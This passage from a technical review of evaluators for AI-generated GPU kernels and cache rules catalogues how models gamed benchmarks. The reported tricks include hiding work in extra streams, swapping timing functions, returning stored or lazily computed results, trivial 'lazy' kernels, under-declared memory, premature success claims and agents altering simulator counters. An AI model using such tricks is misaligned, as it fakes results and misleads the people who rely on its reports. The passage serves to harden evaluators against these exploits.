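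*Dr. Kernel*, which uses a bonus of 1, reports the same tendency and calls it "lazy optimization". During training, the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, while the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast stalled after about 100 steps. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. The new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time, so even an infinitely fast version would have made no noticeable difference. A validity check could not catch this, because the program gives the right answer and the kernel really runs.

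Baronio and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their stronger model, and their ban on PyTorch operations made it a validity failure. The ban is effective, but it also excludes programs that use PyTorch for one step and a new kernel for another, and the fastest program may well be one of these. *Dr. Kernel* leaves such programs valid and changes the reward. A correct kernel gets a further bonus equal to the share of GPU time spent in code that the model wrote. In a better solution to the same example, this share was 86%. With a speedup of 1.5, that solution would score 1 + 1.5 + 0.86 = 3.36, against 2.00 for the lazy one, and the chance of success needed to justify the attempt would fall from 80% to 60%.

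Training also discards most lazy answers, which applies the death penalty to programs that are correct but not worth learning from. It never uses a kernel that accounts for less than 30% of GPU time, always keeps one above 40%, and keeps those in between with a probability that rises from 0 to 1.

*Dr. Kernel* argues that the new bonus can't encourage inefficient code because it never exceeds 1, so the speedup dominates. The formula doesn't quite support this. A program made up entirely of the model's own kernels that runs at half of PyTorch's speed scores 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, more than the lazy program's 2.00. It may be a useful step towards a fast program, but it is worse to use than the lazy one.

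Together, the two changes raised the share of kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. On KernelBench's second level, where each task combines several operations, the full training method increased this share from 5.6% to 20% for a model with 8 billion parameters. The share at least as fast as PyTorch rose from 8.8% to 46%, so more than half of these kernels had a speedup below 1.2. When the reference code was compiled with PyTorch's own compiler, which already merges many operations, only 0.8% of the model's kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast.

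## What to tell the generator about a failure

A penalty score ranks a failed candidate, but it doesn't explain the failure. Most evaluators therefore also give the generator *validation feedback*, which is information about why a candidate failed. A language model can read an error message and fix the bug, whereas STOKE can only make another random change. But the model may fix only the case in the message, or use the message to find a gap in the tests.

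### Five levels of detail

The table lists five kinds of message, from the least revealing to the most.

| Message | What it helps the generator repair | What it lets the generator fit |
|---|---|---|
| A bare failing score | Almost nothing, though the generator can undo its last change | The expected answers, by slow trial and error |
| The kind of failure, such as "doesn't compile" or "wrong result" | The right part of the program | Little more than a bare score does |
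| The failing step | The operation where the output first breaks a rule | The particular test that failed |
| A counterexample, meaning an input with its correct and actual outputs | The exact mistake, even a rare one | That input, whose answer the program can store |
| The checker's source code | Misunderstandings of the rules | Everything the checker doesn't test |

Even scores leak information about fixed tests. Suppose there are 20 test cases with yes-or-no answers, and a search produces programs that only print a stored list of 20 answers. If the evaluator returns pass or fail, the search needs about 524,000 attempts on average to find the right list, half of the 2^20 possibilities. If it returns the number of correct answers, 21 attempts are enough, because changing one answer at a time shows whether each change helped. If it returns the list of failed cases, the search can flip those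 answers and pass every test on its second attempt.

Nobody could reconstruct a kernel's output of a million numbers this way, so the problem mostly affects tasks with few tests and short outputs. A counterexample is riskier because it contains a complete input and its answer. But if the evaluator draws fresh inputs for every candidate, a stored answer is useless on the next test, so the evaluator can return counterexamples freely. It can also keep old counterexamples as extra tests, as STOKE does, in case the bug comes back.

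### Three messages for one illegal gate

Suppose a language model rewrites the router from the earlier four-qubit example, and the new router produces the illegal output that the replay rejected there: CX(0,1), CX(0,2), CX(2,3). The evaluator could return any of these messages:

- "Score: −1."
- "Invalid output. A two-qubit gate acts on unconnected qubits."
- "Invalid output at operation 2 of 3, CX(0,2). Qubit 0 holds a and qubit 2 holds c. The hardware connects only 0-1, 1-2 and 2-3. The router has inserted no SWAPs so far."

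The score alone doesn't show the generator whether the router crashed, dropped a gate or broke a hardware rule. The message about unconnected qubits suggests a problem in the code that inserts SWAPs. The detailed message also shows that the router ran a blocked gate without trying to move any qubits, so the bug is probably in the test that decides whether a gate may run.

The detailed message also makes a bad repair easy. The generator could add a special case that inserts SWAP(0,1) before CX(a,c). The router would then pass this test but still fail on a program that contains CX(b,d). To catch this, the evaluator can run the repaired router on circuits that no message has mentioned and replay its output.

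Adding a suggested fix such as "insert SWAP(1,2)" would be a mistake, because it would lead to two SWAPs instead of one. Replaying the output shows which rule it broke, but not the best way to satisfy it.

### Experiments that vary only the feedback

*CUDA Beaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) collects 213 GPU programming tasks in which code from a language model failed, along with the error logs. A model gets five attempts at each repair. By default, a repair counts only if it is correct and at least 0.7 times as fast as a reference implementation. For a wrong result, the detailed feedback includes the input's shape, the tolerance, the largest and average errors and some of the mismatched values.

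Li and colleagues varied the level of feedback for six models and kept everything else the same. GPT-5.4 gained the most, repairing 31.0% of tasks with no feedback and 43.7% with detailed diagnostics, a difference of 27 tasks. The model least affected by feedback varied by only 3.8 points between its best and worst levels, or about eight tasks, which could easily be chance. Kimi-k2.6 did best at the middle level and worse with more detail.

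Feedback should also be compared with trying again. Li and colleagues gave seven models either five attempts with feedback after each one, or five fresh attempts that each started from the original failure. Four models did better with feedback, by up to 9.9 points, and two did better with fresh attempts. GPT-5.4 did 5.6 points better with fresh attempts, even though it had gained the most from detailed messages. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the fresh attempts also used a setting that makes the model's answers more random.

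Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, ran a similar test on whole searches. Their main benchmark has 40 programming contest problems with no known exact solution. Each search may spend 600,000 tokens per problem, including every call to the model. After testing a program on public cases, the evaluator returns:

- how many cases ended with each status
- the average and total score
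- the scores of the first 20 cases
- the slowest running time
- up to three error messages

In the refinement searches, the next prompt contains the best program so far and its feedback. If the latest program was not an improvement, the prompt also contains that program and its feedback. The search never uses results from the hidden cases, which serve only to evaluate the final program.

Xu and colleagues then reduced the feedback to the number of valid cases and the total score. In a search that repeatedly refines programs written from scratch, the model fully repaired 36% of partly failing programs in the next turn, down from 52%. Removing only the error messages lowered the rate to 41%, so the loss of those messages accounts for about two thirds of the drop.

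The effect on the final score is less clear. The score fell by 13 to 42 points in every reduced version, on scores of around 1,500, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues estimate that three runs per search can detect differences of about 61 points, so the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss. A modest loss is plausible, because a search that can't repair one program can often generate another.

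A search also needs enough turns to use the feedback. The search method FlashEvolve starts most attempts from the best program so far and stops each of those attempts after two turns without improvement. On one contest problem, its best program passed no public test cases, so others that also passed none counted as ties rather than improvements. In one set of three runs, none of the 198 programs it wrote were valid. A simpler search with the same kind of feedback kept refining without a cutoff, and 46% of its programs were valid.

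### Repair systems that change several things at once

Evidence from compiler repair shows larger effects, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tools that help agents fix bugs in LLVM. The tools reproduce the bug and return a stack trace if the compiler crashed, or a counterexample if it produced wrong code. They also rebuild the compiler after each change, run the relevant tests and return any failures.

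With these tools, a general-purpose coding agent running DeepSeek V3.2 produced patches that passed all tests for 38.9% of 229 bugs. Without them, it did so for 24.0%, a relative drop of 38%. Zheng and colleagues removed the reproduction step, the testing tool and the final validation together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. Even without them, the agent could still run Alive2 and LLVM's own tools. The experiment therefore measures the value of a prepared repair environment, and the messages are only one part of that environment.

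The success rate rose from 14.5% to 31.9% for wrong-code bugs and from 28.1% to 41.9% for crashes. The larger gain for wrong-code bugs might mean that counterexamples are especially useful, but there were only 69 of these bugs, so the gain amounts to about 12 more repairs.

The test pass rate also overstates the agent's success. An LLVM maintainer reviewed the patches that passed and judged only 37% of this agent's valid, which lowers its success rate with the tools from 38.9% to 14.4%. Test feedback can steer an agent towards a patch that passes the tests without properly fixing the bug.

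*Understanding Agent-Based Patching of Compiler Missed Optimizations* (Guan, Wang and Li, 2026) gives an example of how narrow such a patch can be. In one missed optimisation, the code takes the larger of *a* and 10 and then subtracts 10, which LLVM can do with a single operation, a subtraction that stops at zero. An agent that sees only this example may write a rule for the number 10, even though the same rule works for any suitable constant.

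Guan and colleagues' evaluator returns build errors, failures in LLVM's ordinary tests, Alive2 failures and any increase in the optimised code's estimated running time. A failure in the ordinary tests doesn't block a patch, since those tests sometimes reject good code. They withhold the tests that LLVM's developers wrote for the optimisation and use them only to judge the final patch. On 43 real cases, the agents often optimised the example they had seen, but many patches covered only part of what the developers intended. A general instruction to write broader rules helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

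All agents in this study received the same kinds of feedback, so it provides no evidence of how much the feedback helped.

CodeEvolve, a system from Salesforce, repairs invalid candidates before they can enter the population. A repair agent collects the compiler and test errors, asks the model for a fix and runs the checks again. Borra, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeEvolve*, added its components one step at a time in runs of 20 iterations:

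| Version | Valid programs out of 20 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve | 7.9 | 0.9415 |
| Also discards invalid programs | 9.8 | 0.9419 |
| Also has better context and selection of parents | 13.6 | 0.9470 |
| Also has the repair agent | 19.5 | 0.9495 |

Only the last step adds the repair agent, so the relevant comparison is the rise from 13.6 to 19.5 valid programs out of 20. But the repair agent also gives the model more attempts. If each attempt succeeds 68% of the time, as 13.6 out of 20 suggests, and failures are independent, three attempts without feedback would produce a valid program 1 − 0.32³, or 97%, of the time, which is 19.3 out of 20. Real failures probably cluster on difficult changes, so blind retries would probably do worse than this. To isolate the effect of the feedback, Borra and colleagues would have to compare the repair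 agent with one that makes the same number of calls without seeing the errors.

The best score rose by 0.0025 in the last step, less than its variation between runs. The average quality of all programs improved more clearly over the four versions, but someone who wants a single fast program cares mainly about the best one.

### Repairs that give up the speed

A model given an error message tends to focus on fixing that error, and the easiest fix is often to remove the complicated code that caused it. Li and colleagues use the term "repair by degeneration" for when a model replaces an optimised GPU program with a simpler, slower one that passes the tests, without finding out why the original failed. Their message templates include instructions to make the program compile, run within its limits or return the right numbers, but none to keep it fast.

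To measure the problem, Li and colleagues looked at repairs that succeeded on the second attempt or later. About a third of these were slower than the reference implementation, with a range of 9.1% to 56.2% across models. They compared these repairs with the same model's first-attempt repairs and treated the difference as a sign of degeneration. However, the loop stops as soon as a repair passes, so the early and late repairs come from different tasks. The tasks that need more attempts are probably harder, which could also make the late repairs slower.

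GPT-5.4 repaired 55.5% of the programs when there was no speed requirement, but only 15.5% when a repair had to run at 1.5 times the reference's speed. Some of this drop must come from tasks where even a perfect repair would not be that fast.

Suppose a valid parent in an evolutionary search has a speedup of 1.2, and a child with a promising new idea fails to compile. The model repairs the child by deleting the idea, and the repaired program has a speedup of 0.8. A hard gate accepts this program because it is correct. Its low score keeps it from winning, but the search has used an iteration without properly testing the idea. An evaluator can limit the damage by giving the model the parent's speed along with the error, and by comparing each repaired program with its parent. If the repair is slower, the search can discard it and try the idea again.

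It also helps to stop a repair that is not making progress. Li and colleagues end the loop if the model resubmits the same code or gets the same error three times in a row. Of the six models they analysed this way, four mostly got stuck on the same bug, and two mostly resubmitted code that had already failed.

### A stop rule that returns unmet conditions

Agents that run for hours also often declare success too early. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes KernelSeek, a coding agent that makes an existing GPU kernel faster. Whenever the agent tries to stop, a small program checks the evaluator's results against a list of conditions. If any are unmet, the program returns them to the agent, which has to continue. In the archived sessions, this rule sent the agent back to work 59 times.

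Typically, the new kernel must be at least as fast as the original in every scenario, meaning every tested combination of input sizes and features. Oliaro and colleagues found that if the condition uses an average instead, the agent satisfies it with the scenarios it is good at. For example, if a kernel runs at 2.0 times the original's speed in 13 scenarios and at 0.6 times in another 13, the geometric mean is √(2.0 × 0.6), or about 1.10. The kernel would meet a condition on the average while being much slower in half of the scenarios.

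Their own results show how much an average can hide. When a person asked which configurations were lowering the average, the agent made a table and found that three groups were running on a slow backup kernel at 0.01 times the speed of FlashAttention-3, the existing kernel they wanted to beat. Fixing this raised the average from 0.44 to 0.96 in four hours. The agent could have made the table at any time, so a good evaluator should return the worst scenarios by default. The overall goal was also an average against FlashAttention-3, and the final kernel averaged 1.16 times its speed but was still slower in 47 of 182 scenarios.

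Requiring every scenario to pass can reject good kernels when measurements are noisy. If each of 182 scenarios has an independent 1% chance of appearing slower than it is and failing, a kernel that meets the condition everywhere will pass only 16% of the time (0.99^182). The condition therefore needs a small tolerance or repeated measurements of the scenarios that fail.

Judging kernels by their worst scenario may also be a poor way to choose which candidates to build on. An earlier agent by the KernelSeek team adopted a new kernel only if it improved the worst scenario. It stalled at half the speed of FlashAttention-3, although 312 of its 313 candidates were correct. Oliaro and colleagues think the rule discouraged major rewrites, which often make a kernel slower before they make it faster. This is only a possible explanation, because the agent differed from KernelSeek in many other ways,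 including the lack of human guidance. An engineer can easily avoid the problem by letting the search continue from imperfect kernels and applying the strict condition only at the end.

Oliaro and colleagues also tried letting a language model judge whether the agent had met its goal. The model accepted the agent's claim of success while the kernel was still well below the required speed. After a person objected, the agent raised two of the slowest results from 0.20 and 0.34 times the speed of the existing kernel to 0.66 and 0.77. In another case, the judge twice accepted that a hardware limit prevented further progress, but the agent later raised the speed from 0.84 to about 0.95. One line of code can compare measured speeds with a threshold, so there was no need for a model that a confident explanation could mislead.

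### Whether to show the checker

Google Cloud advises users of AlphaEvolve to put the scoring logic in a separate file that the model can't see. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also hides the checking code from agents, in 32 tasks where they speed up scientific programs. An agent has eight hours and can run a public test any number of times. The test rebuilds the program, runs it, typically on two inputs, and reports whether the output is correct and how long the program took. In most tasks, it also reports the baseline's time or the speedup. If something fails, it reports which step failed.

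After the run, a private verifier rebuilds the program and typically tests it on four inputs. In most tasks, the agent has not seen some of these inputs, which are often larger or freshly randomised. Only the verifier's results count towards the score.

Of 512 final programs from 16 agents, 472 passed the private checks. Agents can therefore usually write correct programs without seeing how the checker works. No agent in the benchmark had access to the checking code, so the results don't show how many shortcuts secrecy prevented.

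There are good reasons to keep the test inputs secret but share the rules. The ReLU shortcut in KernelBench, for example, depended on the range of the test inputs, which the prompt disclosed. But an agent that doesn't know the tolerance or the permitted edits will waste attempts on programs that can't pass. Accelerate Bench states its correctness requirements, timing boundaries and permitted edits in each task.

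The risk of publishing a checker depends on how complete it is. The source code of a test suite can reveal untested cases, but a correct replay has none to reveal because it checks every operation of every output. Keeping a weak checker secret doesn't make it safe, because a search can find a gap by accident, as in the cache experiment by Poudel and colleagues.

Users of AlphaEvolve also have to find out which messages reach the model. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* says that AlphaEvolve automatically adds the evaluator's remarks to later prompts, and recommends specific, concise remarks over "evaluation failed" or a very long log. Its *Scoring approaches* recommends returning the sub-scores in the same way, so that the model can reason about trade-offs. Google Cloud's description of the evaluator's architecture says that logs and details of failures also go into future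 prompts. But its advice on implementation patterns says that AlphaEvolve doesn't use the failure type and logs "as a search signal", and that they are useful for analysis afterwards.

The two statements may be about different cases. The advice on implementation patterns concerns programs that fail the first tier of tests. AlphaEvolve ignores these programs, so their logs may never appear in a prompt. Programs that run but give wrong results can still become parents, and their logs may then appear in the prompt. Alternatively, "search signal" may refer only to the choice of parents.

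A user can run a short trial to check whether compile errors reach the generator. The evaluator adds a harmless request to every compile error message, such as a request to include an unusual word in a comment, and the user looks for that word in later candidates. If the word never appears, the user can put warnings about the most common errors in the task description, which AlphaEvolve includes in every prompt.

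## Ways to raise the performance score without better code

After a candidate passes its validity checks, the evaluator scores its performance, usually with this formula:

speedup = baseline time / measured time

This ratio can rise even if the code is no faster. Some of the work may run outside the timed section, or the baseline may be slower than the software people actually use. The candidate may also get its result from the reference implementation instead of computing it. The formula also leaves out memory and other resources the code uses. Many of these tricks leave the output correct, so a validity check can't catch them.

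### Work outside the timed window

A program on the CPU gives work to the GPU by adding it to a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for the result. KernelBench's original evaluator put a start marker and an end marker in the main stream and measured the time between them. If a kernel does most of its work in a second stream, the end marker can record a time before that work has finished. The output still passes, because the evaluator waits for the GPU to finish all its work before comparing results.

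Suppose the baseline and the candidate both take 1.8 milliseconds to do the same work. If only 0.1 milliseconds of the candidate's work runs in the main stream, the measured speedup is 1.8 / 0.1 = 18.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this exploit while using reinforcement learning to train a model on KernelBench's 250 tasks. In their first version, 82 of the 250 generated kernels hid work in extra streams, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18 times. If that figure is an ordinary average and the other 168 kernels averaged a speedup of 1.5 times, the 82 must have averaged about 52 times.

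Instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop this, so they changed the timer to make the main stream wait for all the candidate's other streams before the evaluator records the end time. With this and other corrections, the final system had a mean speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42 times. The mean is much higher because a few kernels had very large speedups, up to 120 times.

An evaluator can also time the kernel inside the software that will use it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel in a real AI framework and measures how long the language model takes to produce its first token and each later one. Hidden work either delays these tokens or finishes too late and spoils the output. But a kernel may account for only a small part of the total time. If it takes 5% of the total, doubling its speed makes the whole program only 2.6% faster, which timing noise can easily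 hide.

### Stored and postponed results

Some of the CUDA-L1 kernels returned stored answers, as in SOL-ExecBench. They looked up each answer by the input's memory address, so they returned the old answer even if the data there had changed. This should fail a correctness test, but in a few cases the old answer was within the test's tolerance of the new one.

A kernel can even pass without calculating anything. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do this by receiving the memory that the reference implementation has just used. The correct answer is still there, and the evaluator reads it as the kernel's output. Running the reference in a separate process prevents this, as does overwriting the memory before the kernel starts.

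Other candidates postpone the work by returning an object that looks like an array but calculates its contents only when something reads them. The correctness check triggers the calculation after the timer has stopped. Li, Wang and colleagues learned of this trick from users on GitHub. Their evaluator now checks that the output is an ordinary array backed by real memory before it stops the timer.

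Checking the outputs of the timed runs themselves gives more general protection. Suppose a kernel skips its work in half of the timed runs, which roughly doubles its apparent speed. If the evaluator checks five timed runs at random, it misses the trick only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). A kernel that skips one run in ten is harder to catch, but its apparent speed rises by only about 11%.

### Defences in SOL-ExecBench

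Lin and colleagues met most of these exploits when they ran optimisation agents on SOL-ExecBench. Their evaluator flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| Exploit | Submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating in a less precise number format | 259 | Tighter tolerances |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | Checking before and after each run that these functions are unchanged |
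| Hiding work in other streams | 100 | A ban on extra streams, and a forced wait for unfinished work |
| Returning stored results | 67 | Fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses |
| Other tricks, such as background threads | 29 | Counting threads, repeated tests on random inputs, and a language model that reads the code |

The count covers only the exploits that the evaluator detected. Whether code in the largest category is an exploit also depends on the rules of the task. Lin and colleagues allow a kernel to use a less precise format internally if its inputs and outputs have the right types and the result meets a tight tolerance. The same code could be a legitimate optimisation in one task and an exploit in another, so the task description should specify which formats are allowed.

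The evaluator also clears the GPU's cache before every timed run. Otherwise, data from the previous run would still be in fast memory and make the kernel appear faster than it would be in normal use. Each submission runs in its own process, so it can't interfere with the evaluation of the next one.

The ban on multiple streams excludes some honest programs that use them to overlap independent work. Lin and colleagues accept this because large-language-model kernels usually gain little from multiple streams. The defences also rely on PyTorch's memory manager, which can put kernels written outside PyTorch at a disadvantage when a task needs more than half of the GPU's memory.

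Such exploits are now common enough to serve as test material for evaluators. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collects 15 strategies from public reports about KernelBench, including the post-mortem of Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, an early case from 2025. Eleven of the 15 target the timing or correctness tests instead of the problem.

### Lucky measurements

Even a timer that has not been tampered with gives slightly different results each time, so a search that keeps the best score also favours lucky measurements. Suppose 100 candidates are as fast as the baseline, and each measured speedup has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. The best candidate will typically appear about 5% faster than the baseline. Measuring it again removes most of this false gain if the new measurement replaces the old one.

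Li, Wang and colleagues found that timing noise destabilised training, so they spent 30 minutes measuring each candidate. They ran it on a dedicated GPU, alternating with the baseline in random order so that neither always benefited from a warm GPU. They then split the measurements into seven groups, discarded the result if the groups disagreed too much, and otherwise took the median of the group averages.

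They still saw occasional false jumps, so they remeasured any speedup above 3, or more than twice the previous record, on a second GPU and required the two results to agree within 10%. This check catches a GPU that behaved oddly during one test, but not a kernel that hides its work from the timer, because that kernel would produce the same false result on the second GPU.

Dozens of the original KernelBench tasks ran for only microseconds, so launching a kernel could take longer than the calculation. If launching takes 10 of a program's 13 microseconds, a kernel that calculates twice as fast gets a speedup of only 13 / 11.5 = 1.13. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the arrays so that most tasks would take 1 to 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

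### Kernels that do none of the work

Sometimes the time and the output are both right, but the candidate's own code contributed nothing to them. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe six ways in which this happened while they trained GPT-5 to write kernels:

| Name | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the reference operation directly |
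| Identity kernel | Calls the reference operation, then uses its own kernel to copy the result |
| No-op kernel | Runs a kernel that changes nothing, for example by adding zero |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result |
| Ghost optimization | Contains a new kernel in a branch that never runs |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a new kernel and never calls it |

A search for faster software has little to fear from these programs, since they run at about the reference's speed and gain almost nothing. They do more harm in training, where a correct answer earns a reward even if it isn't faster. Tehrani and colleagues give an incorrect kernel 0 and a correct one with speedup *s*

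reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* − 0.8))

Their baseline is PyTorch code compiled with TorchInductor, PyTorch's own compiler. Before training, GPT-5's correct kernels averaged 0.73 times the baseline's speed, which earns 0.48. A program that only called existing code and matched the baseline would earn 0.55. Without further checks, training would favour calling existing code over a typical genuine attempt to write a kernel. Baronio and colleagues saw a similar preference for copied code when they trained Kevin.

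Tehrani and colleagues first check the source code automatically. The check lists the kernels the program defines, then follows every name reachable from the point where the evaluator calls the program. If it reaches no kernel, the reward is 0.

This catches a forgotten kernel and a program that calls the reference without defining any kernel. The other four types can pass because the check follows names without running the code. A ghost optimisation mentions its kernel in a branch that never runs, but the check still finds the name. An identity kernel does run. For these cases, a second copy of GPT-5 reads the code and looks for the known types, with an extra category for new ones.

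KernelBench has a simpler checker that searches the source code for suspicious patterns. simonguozirui (2025), in *Static Kernel Code Checker*, warns that the list of patterns is incomplete and doesn't replace checks at run time. For example, some submissions to SOL-ExecBench contained machine code disguised as ordinary text, which a reader of the source can't inspect. Recording which kernels the GPU runs, and for how long, avoids this problem. *Dr. Kernel* does this when it rewards a program for the share of GPU time spent in the program's own kernels.

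Whether a library call counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the task. A company that wants a faster program should welcome a good library call, but a benchmark of kernel writing has to exclude it, or the score will reflect the library's code instead of the model's. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for neural processing units, explicitly requires that the submitted kernel be the code that the evaluator measures.

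### A baseline that is too slow

A slow baseline can inflate the measured speedup even when the candidate code does not exploit the benchmark. KernelBench's standard baseline runs PyTorch in ordinary 32-bit precision, which leaves some of the GPU's fastest hardware unused.

Recent NVIDIA GPUs have Tensor Cores, special units that multiply small blocks of matrices quickly. A format called TF32 lets them process 32-bit numbers by keeping only 10 of the 23 binary digits after the leading digit. It can still represent the same range of sizes. The loss of precision rarely matters for neural networks, and large matrix multiplications can run up to eight times as fast. PyTorch users can turn TF32 on with one line of code.

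Suppose a task takes PyTorch 8 milliseconds without TF32 and 2 milliseconds with it. A candidate that uses Tensor Cores and takes 2.5 milliseconds has a speedup of 3.2 over PyTorch without TF32. Its speedup over PyTorch with TF32 is only 0.8, so a user would be better off turning on TF32.

For KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 in the baseline and added the hidden inputs that exposed the ReLU shortcut. The geometric mean speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. None of the seven models exceeded 1.0 at any of the three difficulty levels.

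They split the fall by level instead of giving one division for the whole benchmark:

| GPT-5.5's speedup | Single operations | Chains of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| After one correction | 1.17 (hidden inputs) | 0.88 (TF32) |
| After both corrections | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The TF32 baseline caused nearly all of the fall on chains of operations, which often include a matrix multiplication. On single operations, the hidden inputs lowered the result by 15% and the TF32 baseline lowered it by a further 23%. On 53 of the 250 tasks, the TF32 baseline alone at least halved the speedup of one or more models, and both corrections mattered on another six.

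A single exploit distorts a benchmark's score much less when the benchmark reports the geometric mean of speedups instead of the ordinary average. If 99 kernels match the baseline and one has a false speedup of 374 times, the geometric mean is 374^(1/100), or 1.06, while the ordinary average is 4.73.

The figure of 0.88 comes from models that Zhang and colleagues tested in May 2026. Each model had five independent attempts per task and could not revise a kernel after seeing its errors or speed. Newer models, and agents that can test and improve their code, may do much better.

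The comparison may also understate some candidates' speedups. Zhang and colleagues say their method only replaces the baseline's timing and adds correctness tests. If the candidates were timed without TF32, any that used PyTorch for matrix multiplication would have run with the slow setting while the baseline ran with the fast one.

One of their examples fits this explanation. The baseline took about 0.95 milliseconds, including 0.8 for the matrix multiplication, and GPT-5.5 merged only the remaining steps. Its program had a speedup of 0.21, which means it took about 4.5 milliseconds. They say the matrix multiplication was so fast that merging the other steps hardly helped. That would explain a small gain, but not a program almost five times slower. An evaluator can remove this doubt by timing both programs again with the same settings.

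Results in BF16, a 16-bit format, support this concern. PyTorch uses Tensor Cores for BF16 by default, so neither program depends on the TF32 setting. GPT-5.5's speedup on chains of operations was 1.63 in BF16, compared with 0.85 in the corrected 32-bit test. Part of the difference is probably real, because matrix multiplication takes less time in BF16, which makes time saved elsewhere matter more.

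A stronger baseline also reduced the gains in CUDA-L1. On KernelBench's complete neural networks, Li, Wang and colleagues measured a median speedup of 1.94 over ordinary PyTorch, but only 1.13 over a mode of PyTorch's compiler that reduces the time spent launching kernels. An evaluator should therefore compare against the best version readily available to the user, with its usual settings turned on.

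SOL-ExecBench reduces the influence of the baseline by also using the shortest time that the hardware should allow. If *B* is the baseline's time, *K* the candidate's and *L* this limit, then

score = (*B* − *L*) / ((*K* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*))

A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. With a limit of 50 microseconds, a baseline of 100 and a candidate of 75, the score is 50 / (25 + 50) = 0.67. If the baseline took 200 microseconds instead, the same candidate would score 0.86, and its speedup would double from 1.33 to 2.67. A slower baseline still raises the score, but can't raise it above 1.

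### Costs that the score leaves out

A kernel can save time by using more memory, for example by storing a second copy of some data in a more convenient order. A score based only on speed does not penalise this. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch.

Memory savings were less common in larger programs. GPT-5.5's kernels saved memory on 82% of single operations but only 36% of complete neural networks. Using more memory did not always make a program faster. Gemini 3 Flash rearranged a network's weights in advance, which raised peak memory to 1.81 times the baseline's and made the program almost four times slower.

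Memory can matter more than speed when a GPU serves many users. Suppose a GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory and each request needs 10, so it can handle eight requests at once. A new kernel is twice as fast but needs 30 gigabytes per request. The GPU can now handle only two at once, and if the time per request doesn't depend on how many run together, its total output falls by half.

The simplest defence is to reject any solution that uses more than a set amount of memory, such as 10% above the baseline. A limit suits most tasks better than a weighted sum of speed and memory, because the user usually knows how much memory is available but not how many gigabytes a millisecond is worth. The evaluator should measure memory for the whole process, because PyTorch's counter, which KernelBench-Verified uses, leaves out memory that a kernel allocates outside PyTorch.

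### Costs that the candidate reports itself

Some evaluators count memory but use the candidate's own figure for it. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) ran into this in *VULCAN*, where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote rules for a cache, a small, fast store that keeps recently used objects. These eviction rules choose which object to remove when the cache is full. The researchers tested them in the simulator libCacheSim on ten recordings of real storage traffic and compared the results with FIFO, a simple rule that removes the object that has been in the cache longest.

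An eviction rule may need to store extra data about each object, such as how often users request it. Each rule specifies how many bytes this data takes, and the simulator uses that number to check whether another object fits.

In an evolutionary search of 50 iterations, several rules, including the best-scoring one, declared 16 bytes per object but used up to 40. The simulator let these rules keep more objects than the cache could really hold, which raised the share of requests they answered.

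The advantage shrinks as objects get larger. A cache of 1,000,000 bytes has room for 7,142 objects of 100 bytes each when the rule uses 40 extra bytes per object. If the rule declares only 16, the simulator admits 8,620 objects, or 21% more. With objects of 4,000 bytes, the same false figure adds about 0.6%.

Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the declarations by hand. The best rule then improved on FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66%, depending on the recording, so the search had also found something useful. *VULCAN* gives these figures in its main text, but reports in an appendix that all 50 rules declared too little memory and that the measured improvement was 3% to 5.1%.

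They then gave the task to Claude Code, an agent that can read and edit a whole codebase, in ten separate runs. Four of the ten resulting rules changed internal simulator counters that they were only supposed to read. One rule could free the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program. The tests missed this bug because they used only one of the simulator's two ways of removing an object. The best of the ten rules improved on FIFO by 0.2% to 23%.

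Dwivedula and colleagues class the altered counters as violations of the simulator's rules and don't say that they raised the scores, so the agents may not have been trying to cheat. The results are still hard to trust, because the simulator's records are unreliable if the candidate can change them. The evaluator should itself measure memory and give the candidate only copies of its counters.

### Restricting what the model may write

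An alternative is to limit how much of the code the model writes. In a further experiment, Dwivedula and colleagues had an existing rule select eight objects for possible eviction. The model's function only chose one of the eight, using information such as each object's size and last use. It had no way to declare a memory size or access the simulator.

All the violations disappeared, along with nearly all the gain. When the existing rule was LRU, a standard rule that evicts the object unused for the longest time, the best result was 0.05% to 7.76% better than FIFO, compared with 0.04% to 7.53% for LRU alone. When the existing rule was FIFO, the gain was at most 0.19%.

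Vulcan, the system they built next, gives the model more freedom. For a cache, the model writes a function that scores every object, and the cache removes the object with the lowest score. The model can also request statistics such as moving averages and percentiles. Trusted code calculates and stores them, so the model never manages memory or reports how much it uses.

The model must write its function in Anvil, a small language without pointers, memory allocation, recursion or unlimited loops. Any program that follows Anvil's rules is free of memory errors and always finishes, as long as the trusted code it calls is correct.

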